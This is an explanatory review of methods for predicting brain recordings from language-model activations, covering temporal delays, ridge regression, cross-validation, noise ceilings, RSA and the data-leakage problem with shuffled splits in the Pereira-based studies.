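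Binhuraib and colleagues compared four methods with GPT-2 small on brain recordings of people listening to stories, using the LeBel, Narratives and Little Prince data. Keeping only the last token in each image interval again gave consistently lower scores. The mean and the sum performed about equally, and Lanczos filtering matched or slightly exceeded them. Lanczos filtering places each word's vector at the time the word occurred and computes a smooth weighted average around the time of each image, which removes changes too fast for the scanner to follow. It suits speech because words arrive at irregular intervals.

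### Allowing for the delay

The Pereira data need no further correction for the delay, because the preliminary model that produced one response per sentence already accounted for it. For continuous text, the simplest method is to shift the words by a fixed time. Hadidi and colleagues did this for a third dataset, in which five people listened to eight stories. They paired each image with the words from about 4 seconds earlier. This adds no predictors, but it treats a response that lasts many seconds as if it happened all at once.

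Yang and colleagues used a standard haemodynamic curve instead. For each dimension of the model's vectors, every word adds a copy of the curve that starts when the word is heard and is scaled by the word's value on that dimension. The overlapping copies are then summed. This keeps the number of predictors the same, which helps when data are scarce, but it applies one curve shape to the whole brain. If a voxel responds earlier or later than the standard curve, its score falls, and the score alone can't distinguish this from a lack of relevant information in the language model.

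Delayed copies avoid that assumption. If **h**ₜ is the vector for image *t*, the regression receives

**H**ₜ = [**h**ₜ, **h**ₜ₋₁, …, **h**ₜ₋ₖ]

and fits separate weights for each copy, which lets the timing differ between voxels. The price is that every added delay brings a full set of new predictors.

Binhuraib and colleagues tested how many delayed copies of the activations to include. On the LeBel and Little Prince datasets, scores rose until the delays reached about 9 to 12 seconds, then levelled off or fell as the extra weights began to fit noise. Several studies, including those by Toneva and Wehbe and by Kolling and Toneva, stop at 8 seconds.

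### From four words to 3,072 predictors

In Toneva and Wehbe's analysis of the Harry Potter chapter, a single layer of BERT gives 768 numbers per word. Averaging over the four words of each image still leaves 768 predictors per image.

To predict image 50, the researchers joined the vectors for images 49, 48, 47 and 46 end to end. This gave 3,072 predictors (4 × 768), computed from the 16 words shown over those 8 seconds. They left out the four words shown during image 50 itself, because the blood response to them had barely begun.

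The table of predictors then has 3,072 columns but only about 1,200 rows. *Aligning Brain Activity with Advanced Transformer Models* (2025) confirms that 1,211 images remain after trimming the edges of each run. The edges need care because the delayed copies for a run's first images cover time before the run began. If researchers joined the four runs without a gap, the last words before a break would become predictors of the first images after it.

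Holding out one run at a time for testing leaves about 900 rows for fitting. Each person has 25,000 to 31,000 voxels, and each voxel gets its own 3,072 weights, so a single layer requires 77 to 95 million weights per person. The same method with GPT2-XL would need 6,400 weights per voxel.

### Whether to compress first

Having more than three predictors for every image is a reason to compress the activations. The usual method is principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the activations vary most. *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children* (2026) reduced the activations of Google's Gemma 3 1B to 128 components, which kept 92% of their variance. It then represented the text at three time scales (the current stretch of speech and averages over the last 1.5 and 4.5 seconds) and at four delays. This gave 128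 × 3 × 4 = 1,536 predictors, half as many as in the BERT example despite the extra time scales.

The 92% measures variance in the activations, though, not how much brain-relevant information survived. A direction in which the activations hardly vary might be the one that predicts a particular voxel, but the analysis, which doesn't use the scans, would discard it. Severe compression, such as the ten numbers per word that Aw and colleagues kept, is riskier. Ridge regression has some of the same effect without discarding anything, because it shrinks the weights on low-variance directions more than the others.

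For this reason, some researchers compress features only when necessary. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) applied principal component analysis only to the attention weights, which had far more dimensions than the other features, and kept 20 components. It did not compress the ordinary activations.

If the only concern is computing time, the number of predictors can be reduced without losing information. A table with 900 rows has at most 900 independent directions, however many columns it has. The study of children used this fact to rewrite its predictors in a smaller, exactly equivalent form that leaves the ridge penalty unchanged.

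### Current practice and software

Published studies combine these choices in many ways, as five of them show.

| Study | Text given to the model | Combining words or tokens | Delay | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toneva and Wehbe | last *k* words, *k* varied | mean | 4 copies, 2–8 s | all compared |
| Merlin and Toneva | 20 words | mean | 5 copies, 2–10 s | last |
| Hadidi and colleagues (Pereira data) | passage so far | last token, mean and sum | already in the sentence estimates | best on test data |
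| Yang and colleagues | current sentence | sum weighted by response curve | standard curve | all compared |
| Kolling and Toneva | 256–512 words | Lanczos filter | 4 copies, 2–8 s | 15 of 32, fixed |

These differences make it hard to compare scores across papers, because a gap between two models' scores may come from the preprocessing. They can also distort a comparison within one paper. Kolling and Toneva compared LLaMA2-7B's activations with 65 interpretable features of meaning, which they computed from only ten tokens of context. They point out that some of what only LLaMA2-7B explained may reflect its longer context.

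LITcoder, an open-source library by Binhuraib and colleagues, makes such effects easier to measure. Researchers can change the context method, the way of combining tokens or the number of delays while keeping everything else the same, and run the comparison on three public story datasets. Brain-Score instead fixes every choice, including context length and layer, when someone adds a model or a dataset. Its scores are therefore easy to compare, but a poor choice in a benchmark affects every model scored on it.

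## Fitting an encoding model and scoring its predictions

After the activations are prepared, each sentence or brain image has one row of predictors, and each voxel has one response per row. Experiment 2 of the Pereira data has 384 sentences, so with 1,600 activations from GPT2-XL as predictors, each voxel's model has about four unknown weights per measurement.

### The ridge solution for one voxel

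Ridge regression finds the weights **b** that make the following sum as small as possible:

‖**y** − **Xb**‖² + λ‖**b**‖²

Here **y** holds the voxel's responses to the *n* training sentences. **X** is a table with *n* rows, one per sentence, and *p* columns, one per activation. **b** holds the *p* weights, so **Xb** is the list of predictions. The double bars with a small 2 mean "square every entry and add them up". The first term is therefore the total squared error, the second is the total squared size of the weights, and the penalty λ sets how much the second term counts. The solution has an exact formula:

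**b̂** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **X**ᵀ**y**

**X**ᵀ is **X** with its rows and columns swapped, and **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. **X**ᵀ**y** measures how each activation varies with the voxel's response, and **X**ᵀ**X** measures how the activations vary with one another.

With λ = 0, this becomes ordinary least squares, and the formula can't be used with so many activations. Suppose we fit on 336 of the 384 sentences. **X**ᵀ**X** has 1,600 rows and columns, one for each activation, but 336 sentences can vary along at most 336 independent combinations of activations. At least 1,264 other combinations don't vary in the training data, so their eigenvalues are zero and the matrix has no inverse.

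As a result, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. For example, if the only training sentence has activations 1 and 2 and a voxel response of 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all predict that response exactly. For a new sentence with activations 2 and 1, they predict 10, 7 and 4, and the training data provides no basis for choosing among them.

Schrimpf and colleagues nevertheless used ordinary least squares. Nastase's *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025) asked how that was possible with 1,600 features and guessed at "some pseudo-inverse trick", which Hadidi and colleagues confirm in their published paper. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is (1, 2) in the example. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as λ shrinks towards zero.

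This minimum-norm solution is unique, but it reproduces all the noise in the training responses. Along a combination of activations with eigenvalue *s*, ordinary least squares divides by *s*, so a tiny *s* turns a little noise into a large weight. Ridge divides by *s* + λ instead. With λ = 100, it keeps 91% of the least-squares weight where the eigenvalue is 1,000 and 1% where it is 1. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, ridge beat ordinary least squares for every version of GPT2-XL's activations they tried.

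Ridge regression reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, had about 33,000 images from each of three people, far more than most studies. Their scores rose with the size of the language model up to about 30 billion parameters and then levelled off. They suspect the scores levelled off because of the width of the activations. The 30-billion-parameter model has 7,168 activations per token, which makes 28,672 predictors with four delays. The 66-billion-parameter model has 36,864 predictors with the same delays, more than the number of images.

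Ridge needs little computation because its slow step, inverting a matrix, depends only on the activations, so one inversion serves every voxel. The lasso, a common alternative that sets many weights to exactly zero, needs a new computation for each of perhaps 100,000 voxels, as Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*. *Regularized brain reading with shrinkage and smoothing* (2014) reports that different forms of regularisation predicted about equally well, so choosing ridge loses little accuracy.

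### Nested cross-validation

The penalty λ has to be chosen using the data. If λ is too small, the weights fit noise, and if it is too large, they miss real signal. The usual method is to try many values and keep the one that best predicts held-out sentences. As with the choice of layer, the final score has to come from different sentences. Nested cross-validation keeps the two sets separate by choosing λ in an inner loop and scoring predictions in an outer loop. Hadidi and colleagues use this method in experiment 2.

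1. Set aside 12 of the 96 passages, each on a different topic, as the test set. That leaves 84 passages, or 336 sentences, for training.
2. Divide the 84 passages into seven groups of 12. Fit the regression on six groups with every candidate λ and predict the seventh, then rotate until every group has been predicted.
3. For each voxel, keep the λ that gave the best predictions across the seven groups.
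4. Refit the voxel's weights with that λ on all 336 training sentences.
5. Predict the 48 test sentences, then start again with a different 12 passages, until all 96 have served as test data.

The 26 candidate values of λ were zero and the powers of two from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁹. Testing each value in seven inner rounds for each of the eight outer rounds took 1,456 trial fits per voxel and layer.

Choosing λ separately for each voxel helps because voxels differ in how noisy they are. *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) includes a map from a visual experiment in which better-predicted voxels needed less regularisation. One λ for the whole brain would shrink the weights too much in good voxels or too little in poor ones.

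Researchers also have to decide how to measure "best predictions" in step 3. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, which is mainly what λ controls, so it may be a poor way to choose λ even if the final score is a correlation. In simulations for *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), a study of vision, choosing by correlation often selected the lowest candidate λ, even for reliable voxels, while choosing by squared error never did so for those voxels.

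The penalty treats all weights alike, so the activations need a common scale. Researchers usually standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should compute both numbers from the training sentences and apply them unchanged to the test sentences. Nastase noticed that a draft by Hadidi and colleagues standardised the whole dataset before splitting it, which leaks information from the test set into the training set. The published version uses training statistics only. The leak was probably slight, since it involved averages of the activations and no brain responses, but it is easy to avoid.

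### Banded ridge for groups of different sizes

Many analyses combine the language model's activations with a few simple features, such as the number of words in the sentence. Using a single λ for both groups can shrink the simple features too much. Suppose λ is 3,000, which might suit 1,600 noisy activations. A standardised feature measured on 336 sentences has an eigenvalue of 336 if it is uncorrelated with the others, so ridge keeps 336 / (336 + 3,000), or 10%, of its effect. If 100 activations were identical copies of that feature, their shared eigenvalue would be 33,600 and ridge would keep 92%. A single λ therefore favours information that is spread over many columns, and a comparison of the two groups would underrate the simple features.

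Banded ridge regression gives each group, or band, its own penalty:

‖**y** − **X**₁**b**₁ − **X**₂**b**₂‖² + λ₁‖**b**₁‖² + λ₂‖**b**₂‖²

Sentence length can then have a small penalty λ₁ while the activations keep a large penalty λ₂. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes a convenient way to compute this, which is to divide each band's columns by the square root of that band's penalty and then run ordinary ridge with λ = 1. The predictions are exactly the same as those from fitting with separate penalties.

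Searching for the best penalties takes a lot of computation because each added band multiplies the number of combinations. That study tried 18 penalties per band, which made 324 combinations for two bands and would have made 5,832 for three. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, sampled up to 1,000 random combinations instead. They also tried leaving out each band, since a very large penalty amounts to removing it. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues regard the method's ability to remove useless or redundant bands automatically as one of its main benefits. This removal is less dependable on small datasets. Feghhi and colleagues found that a band could improve predictions on the validation sentences and still worsen them on the test sentences.

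### Correlation and out-of-sample R²

Two scores are in common use. Pearson's *r* measures how closely the predictions ŷ rise and fall with the recorded responses y:

r = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(ŷᵢ − m) / √[Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷᵢ − m)²]

where ȳ is the mean response and *m* the mean prediction over the test sentences. It runs from −1 to 1. Out-of-sample R² compares the model's squared errors with those of a very simple rival, which predicts the voxel's average training response, ȳₜ, for every test sentence:

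R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳₜ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that predicts no better than the training average. A negative R² means the model did worse than the average, usually because it overfitted.

The scores can disagree because *r* ignores the size of the predictions. For a voxel predicted with *r* = 0.3, R² is 0.09, the square of *r*, if the predictions have the ideal scale. R² falls to 0 if they are twice that size and to −0.4 if they vary as much as the recordings themselves, but *r* is 0.3 in all three cases. Feghhi and colleagues prefer R² because it can be read as a share of variance, which makes it easier to work out how much one group of features adds to another.

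Hadidi and colleagues pool the predictions from all test folds before computing a single R², but compute *r* within each fold and average the results. Pooling would bias *r* downwards because each fold's predictions centre on the average of that fold's training responses, which tends to be low when the held-out responses are high.

Noisy voxels can have strongly negative R² values that lower the average, so Feghhi and colleagues set every negative value to zero before averaging. This clipping inflates the average. For example, four voxels with R² of 0.06, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.05 average exactly 0, but after clipping they average 0.02. Even a set of voxels containing only noise would get a positive average, because clipping removes only the negative scores. An error of 0.02 would matter here, since the best combination of features in one of their analyses reached an R² of only about 0.04 in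 experiment 2 and 0.06 in experiment 3.

In a review of the draft by Hadidi and colleagues, Nastase objected to the clipping of negative scores, asked what proportion of voxels it affected, and added that negative scores can reveal faults in an analysis. In the published paper, the researchers first average the scores across each person's voxels and clip only that average, which is much milder.

### Noise ceilings and what "100%" means

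No model can predict the noise in a scan, so researchers estimate the best score that a perfect model could reach. If people saw the same text several times, they can measure how much of a voxel's response recurs. Antonello and colleagues used a test story that each person heard ten times and the formula

r_max = 1 / √(1 + (1/N) · (NP/SP))

where N is the number of repetitions averaged together, SP is the variance of the repeatable signal and NP is the variance of the noise. If noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the ceiling is 0.32 for a single reading, 0.50 for an average of three and 0.73 for an average of ten. So the ceiling depends on how the experimenters averaged their data as well as on the brain.

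Dividing a voxel's *r* by its ceiling gives a normalised score. The ceiling is an estimate, so the score can exceed 1 in very noisy voxels. To limit this, Antonello and colleagues raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25.

The readers of the Harry Potter chapter saw it once, so the ceiling for that dataset can't be estimated from repetitions. The alternative is to predict one person's responses from other people's. Schrimpf and colleagues did this for the Pereira data even though it has repetitions, because they wanted a ceiling for a model of an average human. Kauf and colleagues describe the same procedure in more detail. For each of the five people who completed both experiments, they predicted that person's voxels from the others' voxels, using groups of different sizes. They then extrapolated to an infinitely large group and combined the voxels' values into one ceiling of r = 0.32.

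This ceiling leaves out response patterns that are consistent within one reader but not shared with others, and it depends on a regression trained on few sentences. An encoding model fitted to that same reader could therefore exceed it, so 0.32 is a reference point rather than a strict limit. The ceiling is also extrapolated a long way, from five people to infinitely many.

If a voxel's responses are predicted at r = 0.32, the model predicts 0.32², or about 10%, of their variance. So when GPT2-XL is said to account for 100% of the explainable variance on the Pereira data, it predicts about a tenth of the variance in a typical language voxel's responses. If the ceiling is right, the rest is noise or particular to the individual.

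Scores below 100% are easier to misread. The brain score divides one correlation by another, and variance goes with the square of a correlation. For the Pereira ceiling:

| Brain score | *r* | Share of all variance | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 10% | 100% |
| 75% | 0.24 | 6% | 56% |
| 50% | 0.16 | 3% | 25% |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.6% | 6% |

A model with a brain score of 50% has therefore explained a quarter, not half, of the explainable variance. Schrimpf and colleagues report a score of 32% for GPT2-XL on a story-listening dataset with a ceiling of 0.20. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.064, which means the model explained 0.4% of the variance in the recordings.

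### Is a score better than chance?

A voxel whose activity is unrelated to the text will still get a correlation slightly above or below zero by chance. To estimate how large these chance correlations can be, researchers repeatedly scramble the pairing between predictions and recordings and score each scrambled version. The voxel's p-value is roughly the fraction of scrambled scores that are at least as high as the real one.

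Shuffling individual brain images destroys the resemblance between consecutive images, so the shuffled data behaves as if it held many more independent measurements than the real data. Chance scores then come out too close to zero, and too many voxels look significant. Shuffling whole blocks of images avoids most of this. For the Harry Potter recording, one might cut the sequence into blocks of ten images, or 20 seconds, and shuffle the blocks while keeping the order inside each. Nastase also suggests rotating the whole recording by a random amount, or randomising the phases of its component frequencies, which preserves its autocorrelation.

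Testing 12,155 language voxels at p < 0.05 would produce about 608 false positives even if no voxel had any relation to the text. The standard remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the voxels declared significant. It sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank) / *M*, and declares that voxel and all those before it significant. The procedure also affects how many permutations are needed. With 1,000 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so the procedure must declare at least 243 of the 12,155 voxels significant or none at all.

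To compare two models, Hadidi and colleagues ran a paired t-test in every voxel on the models' squared errors for each sentence. Errors on sentences from the same passage are similar, which makes the test too likely to find a difference. The researchers therefore repeated it with errors averaged within each passage, which cut the sample in experiment 2 from 384 sentences to 96 passages.

They also compared models across people with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models' scores. With ten participants, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or 0.00098, which occurs when the same model scores higher for all ten. With five participants, it is 1/32, or about 0.03. Studies this small can show little more than that an effect is consistent across participants.

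A statistically significant score may still be tiny. With 384 independent sentences, a correlation of 0.1 is significant at the 0.05 level without correction for multiple comparisons, but it corresponds to only 1% of the variance.

### Which voxels to average

An average score depends heavily on which voxels it includes. Pereira's experiment 2 has 92,450 voxels across its nine participants, of which 12,155 belong to the language network. Antonello and colleagues average over the whole cortex when they compare models, while Kolling and Toneva keep only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4. Averages over these different sets of voxels cannot be compared directly.

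The scores under test must not determine which voxels are selected. Picking the voxels that a model predicts best and then reporting its average score on them inflates the result. A localizer scan avoids this because it uses separate data. But Nastase points out that it favours voxels with a uniformly strong response to sentences, whereas an encoding model needs responses that differ from one sentence to the next. The localizer may therefore miss voxels whose responses vary richly with meaning. Hadidi and colleagues accept this as a limitation, and add that simple features such as word rate may predict responses unusually well inside the language network.

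Changing the voxels should also change the ceiling. Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used the 243 sentences of experiment 3 and selected the most reliable tenth of the voxels in regions taken from an anatomical atlas. He then divided the correlations by 0.32, the ceiling that Schrimpf and colleagues had estimated for localizer-defined voxels. Parra reports checking this value with a leave-one-out estimate, but more reliable voxels should have a higher ceiling, and dividing by one that is too low raises every model's score.

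### Comparing similarities instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't use regression, so it needs no training set and has no weights to overfit. Researchers measure how similar each pair of sentences is in the language model's activations and again in the brain images, then correlate the two lists of similarities. If the model and the brain organise the sentences in the same way, pairs that are close in one should be close in the other. The number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2 for *N* sentences, or 73,536 for the 384 sentences, regardless of the number of activations (1,600) or voxels (12,155) per sentence.

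In *Blackbox meets blackbox*, Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) used it to compare brain images from the Harry Potter recordings with GloVe, BERT, the Universal Sentence Encoder (a transformer trained to represent whole sentences) and two recurrent language models, ELMo and GoogleLM. They shifted the text by different amounts to allow for the delay in the blood response, and similarity peaked at 4 seconds for all models. The recurrent models matched the brain images best, and their first layers matched better than their second. Giving some of the models more context made the match worse.

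All the similarities were very low, though, while the similarity between the readers' brains was about 0.55. The ranking has not held up well either. Using regression, Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent gap between recurrent networks and left-to-right transformers.

Abnar and colleagues also found that different regions of one person's brain had more similar structure (0.40) than the same region in different people (0.12). One would expect the opposite if the analysis had mainly captured how the brain handles the story. A likely explanation is that head movements, breathing and slow drifts make some pairs of images look alike in every region of one person's brain. Avoiding fitted weights does not protect against such signals.

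Researchers still use the approach, often alongside regression. Parra compared ridge scores with two measures that fit no regression weights. Centred kernel alignment is similar to RSA and measures how closely two tables of sentence similarities vary together. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two tables of dissimilarities by finding the matching between their sentences that makes the tables agree best, without using the known pairing of sentences. When Parra removed the language models' information about word order, the ridge scores fell by up to 0.4. In the model with the highest ridge score, the alignment curves also flattened and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance grew. Schrimpf and colleagues had likewise reported that their model scores generalized to a comparison of dissimilarity tables.

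*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) applies RSA to tables of how ten dimensions of word meaning relate to one another, for five language models and for human ratings. Ten dimensions give only 45 pairs, so each correlation uses far fewer pairs than the tens of thousands in a sentence-based analysis.

RSA and regression often agree, but not always. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 stimuli with 20 features each and generated a response from those features. They checked how often each method preferred the true features to a rival set in which five had been replaced. Each figure is the success rate over 1,000 simulations. RSA used correlation distances and compared the distance tables with a Pearson correlation.

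| How the response arose | Regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the features | 94.2% | 91.6% |
| Same, with 40 irrelevant features added | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Same as the first row, with the irrelevant features strongly correlated | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| Position in the similarity structure, linear | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| Position in the similarity structure, S-shaped curve | 95.9% | 99.0% |

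The methods mostly agree when the true features differ clearly from the rival's and there is plenty of data. They disagree when many features are irrelevant to the response. Regression can give irrelevant features a weight near zero, but standard RSA weights all features equally, so a block of correlated features can dominate the similarities. RSA's results also depend on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distances, its success rate fell to about 85% in the linear similarity condition.

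The simulations always had more stimuli than features, so they are an imperfect guide to fitting 1,600 activations on a few hundred sentences, where regression is weakest. The results on rescaling are more useful. When Gao and colleagues whitened the features, giving every principal component the same variance, unpenalised regression was unaffected and RSA got worse in every condition. Ridge regression's sensitivity to rescaling is somewhere between the two, because its penalty also depends on how much each component varies.

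Gao and colleagues also combined the methods. They fitted ridge weights from features to voxels, then used held-out stimuli to compare the similarities among the predicted responses with those among the recorded ones. The fitted weights improved the match for both the true and the rival features, but did not consistently make it easier to identify the true ones.

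## Separating training from test data

An encoding score is informative only if the test data are independent of the data used for fitting. Picking test items at random achieves this in many fields, but often not with brain recordings, because images taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading (temporal autocorrelation). When a random split puts one sentence of a passage from the Pereira dataset in the test set, it usually leaves the neighbouring sentences in the training set, and a regression can then predict the response to the test sentence partly from them. Hadidi and colleagues found that this problem accounts for much of what Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021, in the most cited study of this kind.

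### What the 2021 study reported

Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models: three static embeddings, two recurrent networks and 38 transformers. Besides the Pereira sentences, they used ECoG recordings of five patients reading 52 eight-word sentences (Fedorenko and colleagues, 2016) and fMRI recordings of five people listening to eight stories of about five minutes each (Blank and colleagues, 2014). They fitted each regression on 80% of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20%, doing this five times with a different 20% held out each time.

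GPT2-XL reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on the Pereira and ECoG data and 32% on the story data. Earlier models had typically explained at most 30–50% of the predictable signal. Models that scored well on one dataset also tended to score well on the others. Across models, scores correlated at 0.94 between the two Pereira experiments, 0.63 between the Pereira and story data, and 0.50 between the Pereira and ECoG data.

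Models that were better at predicting the next word in a set of Wikipedia articles tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44, averaged across the datasets). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long people spend reading each word (r = 0.65). Even untrained models did well on brain scores, with GPT2-XL averaging about 51% of the ceiling with random weights.

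Schrimpf and colleagues took the link with next-word prediction as strong evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimised to predict upcoming words as a way of extracting meaning. From the untrained models, they inferred that a network's architecture contributes to its match with the brain. More speculatively, they suggested that human cortex may have a built-in structure that makes language quick to learn, and they compared engineers' search for better architectures to evolution.

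Their methods section gives the size of the test sets but doesn't explain how the researchers chose the sentences. They checked for words and phrases shared between the training and test sentences and found little overlap, but that check could not detect a problem with timing.

### How neighbouring sentences leak information

A small calculation shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose that in one voxel, each passage has its own offset, which shifts the responses to all four of its sentences by the same amount. The offset varies across passages with a variance of 1, and each sentence adds independent noise with the same variance. We predict the response to a passage's fourth sentence by averaging the responses to the other three.

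The fourth response has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The average has a variance of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, because averaging three independent noise values cuts their variance to a third. The prediction and the response share only the offset, so their covariance is 1, and the correlation is

r = 1 / √(2 × 4/3) ≈ 0.61

This prediction uses no information about the words. If the researchers hold out the whole passage instead, the training set contains only other passages, whose offsets are unrelated to the held-out passage's offset. The expected correlation then falls to zero.

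A random split sometimes puts a neighbour in the test set as well, but the correlation is still 0.58 with two neighbours in the training set and 0.50 with one. If we test on a random fifth of the 384 sentences in experiment 2, more than 99% of the test sentences have at least one neighbour in the training set. With three neighbours in the training set, an offset that makes up only 22% of the variance in a voxel's responses is enough for a correlation of 0.32, the noise ceiling for the Pereira data.

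Part of a real passage's offset comes from language, since four sentences about the clarinet should evoke related responses. But Feghhi and colleagues point out that much of the brain's activity is unrelated to the task, and any such activity that lasts throughout a passage affects all of its sentences. Slow drifts in the signal do the same. A four-sentence passage takes about 36 seconds, and the filter applied to these recordings has a 200-second cut-off, so it does not remove drifts on the timescale of a passage.

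Repeating the experiment does not solve the problem. The order of the passages changed between sessions, but the sentences of each passage stayed together, so averaging the sessions shrinks the drift-related offset by the same factor as the noise. In the example above, r stays at 0.61.

GPT2-XL's activations contain information about which passage a sentence belongs to, though none about drift or drowsiness. The vector for each sentence depends partly on the sentences before it, so vectors from the same passage resemble one another. A regression with 1,600 weights can use this resemblance to give a test sentence roughly the same offset as its neighbours.

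### OASM, a baseline without any language

In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues reported a baseline, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), that they built to find out how well a model could score from timing alone. The same five researchers used it again in the 2026 study led by Hadidi.

For experiment 2, OASM starts as a table with one row and one column for each of the 384 sentences, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A Gaussian filter then spreads each 1 over the neighbouring sentences of the same passage, stopping at the passage's edges. With the filter width that worked best on the Pereira data in 2024, the first sentence of a four-sentence passage gets values of about 0.35, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15 in its passage's columns, and zeros in the other 380. Sentences from the same passage therefore have similar rows, while rows from different passages have no nonzero columns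 in common. The values depend only on the order of the sentences and the passage boundaries, not on what the sentences say.

If a whole passage is in the test set, every training sentence has zeros in that passage's four columns. The regression then has no data to estimate the weights for those columns, so OASM makes the same prediction for all the test sentences and scores zero. Any score above zero must come from how researchers divided the data.

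Hadidi and colleagues first followed the 2021 procedure closely, with shuffled splits, ordinary least squares and the last token of each sentence. OASM matched or beat GPT2-XL on all three datasets. They then tried averaging and summing the token vectors, and replacing least squares with ridge regression. Ridge regression narrowed the gap on the Pereira data, but GPT2-XL did not significantly outperform OASM on any dataset.

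Two models can have equal scores and still predict different parts of the signal. The researchers therefore fitted a third regression on both sets of features together and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's performance OASM could account for:

Ω = 1 − [R²(both) − R²(OASM)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

If GPT2-XL alone has an R² of 0.10, OASM alone has 0.11, and the two together have 0.13, then GPT2-XL adds 0.02 to OASM. That is 20% of GPT2-XL's own score, so OASM accounts for the other 80%. In the real data, OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained on the Pereira sentences, over 50% on the ECoG recordings and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM significantly improved predictions in only about 20% of the Pereira voxels.

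The 2024 analysis reported 81.5% for Pereira experiment 2 and 62.7% for experiment 3. On the stories, it found that OASM's R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. The ratio is so large mainly because GPT2-XL's R² was almost zero. Another reason is that the story images are only 2 seconds apart, compared with 8 seconds for the Pereira sentences, so neighbouring images are more alike.

These percentages do not measure how much of GPT2-XL's score was an artefact. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that some of what OASM predicts is probably a response to language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic. With a shuffled split, nobody can separate that response from drift and background activity. A high score under such a split is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles the brain, even if part of the score reflects a response to language.

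### What changes with contiguous splits

A contiguous split holds out whole passages, sentences or stories. When Hadidi and colleagues switched to such splits, GPT2-XL's scores fell but stayed above zero. On the Pereira data, GPT2-XL beat OASM in all ten participants, so its activations contain information that carries over to passages left out of the regression's training data.

With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL explained far less than the claimed 100% of the explainable variance. Feghhi and colleagues got an R² of 0.032 in experiment 2 and 0.037 in experiment 3 for its best layer. The ceiling corresponds to an R² of about 0.10, so GPT2-XL explained very roughly a third of the explainable variance. This fraction is uncertain because Schrimpf and colleagues seem to have estimated the ceiling with the same kind of shuffled split, using other people's scans in place of activations, so shuffling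 may have inflated the ceiling too.

The early and late layers of GPT2-XL also predicted the Pereira data best with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers did best with contiguous splits. The layer scores from the two kinds of split were strongly anticorrelated (r = −0.86 when the researchers averaged the tokens). On the ECoG data, the two sets of scores were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. On the stories, they were anticorrelated when the researchers used the mean or sum of the tokens, but not when they used the last token.

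The main figure in the 2021 paper shows middle-to-late layers doing best on the Pereira data, but Feghhi and colleagues found the early-and-late pattern in the scores that Schrimpf and colleagues had released with their code. Feghhi and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Hadidi and colleagues tested 45 models, 36 of them from the original study, and found that shuffling did not raise every score by the same amount, so comparisons between models did not hold.

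| Claim from 2021 | Shuffled splits | Contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right transformers predict the brain best | More often significantly ahead of every other class, on all three datasets | No consistent advantage over bidirectional transformers or recurrent networks |
| Models rank similarly on different datasets (contextual models only) | Significant correlation in every comparison | Significant correlation in 1 of 9 comparisons |
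| Better next-word predictors have higher brain scores (contextual models only) | Significant correlation in 6 of 12 comparisons | No significant correlation |

The restriction to contextual models matters because static embeddings predict both the next word and brain responses poorly, so two static models can produce a correlation that the other 34 models do not show. When Hadidi and colleagues included the two static models, next-word prediction correlated with brain scores on every dataset, even with contiguous splits. Schrimpf and colleagues had reported that the link also held within each class of model. With contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found no such link among bidirectional models, and among left-to-right models they found it only on the Pereira data with the last token.

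These results show that next-word prediction does not explain the differences among contextual models on these three datasets. The brain may still make predictions, and studies with longer stories often do find a correlation between a model's next-word prediction and its brain scores. The 2021 finding that contextual models predict brain responses better than static embeddings held up well. The length and position of each sentence offer a simpler explanation for the high scores of untrained models.

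### How many studies have the fault

Hadidi and colleagues identified eight studies that used shuffled splits. Seven, including the 2021 study, used one or more of the same three datasets, and several of them shared methods or authors with the 2021 study. Only Kauf and colleagues clearly stated that they had shuffled. The others typically did not describe how they chose test items, so readers could not have spotted the problem from the papers alone.

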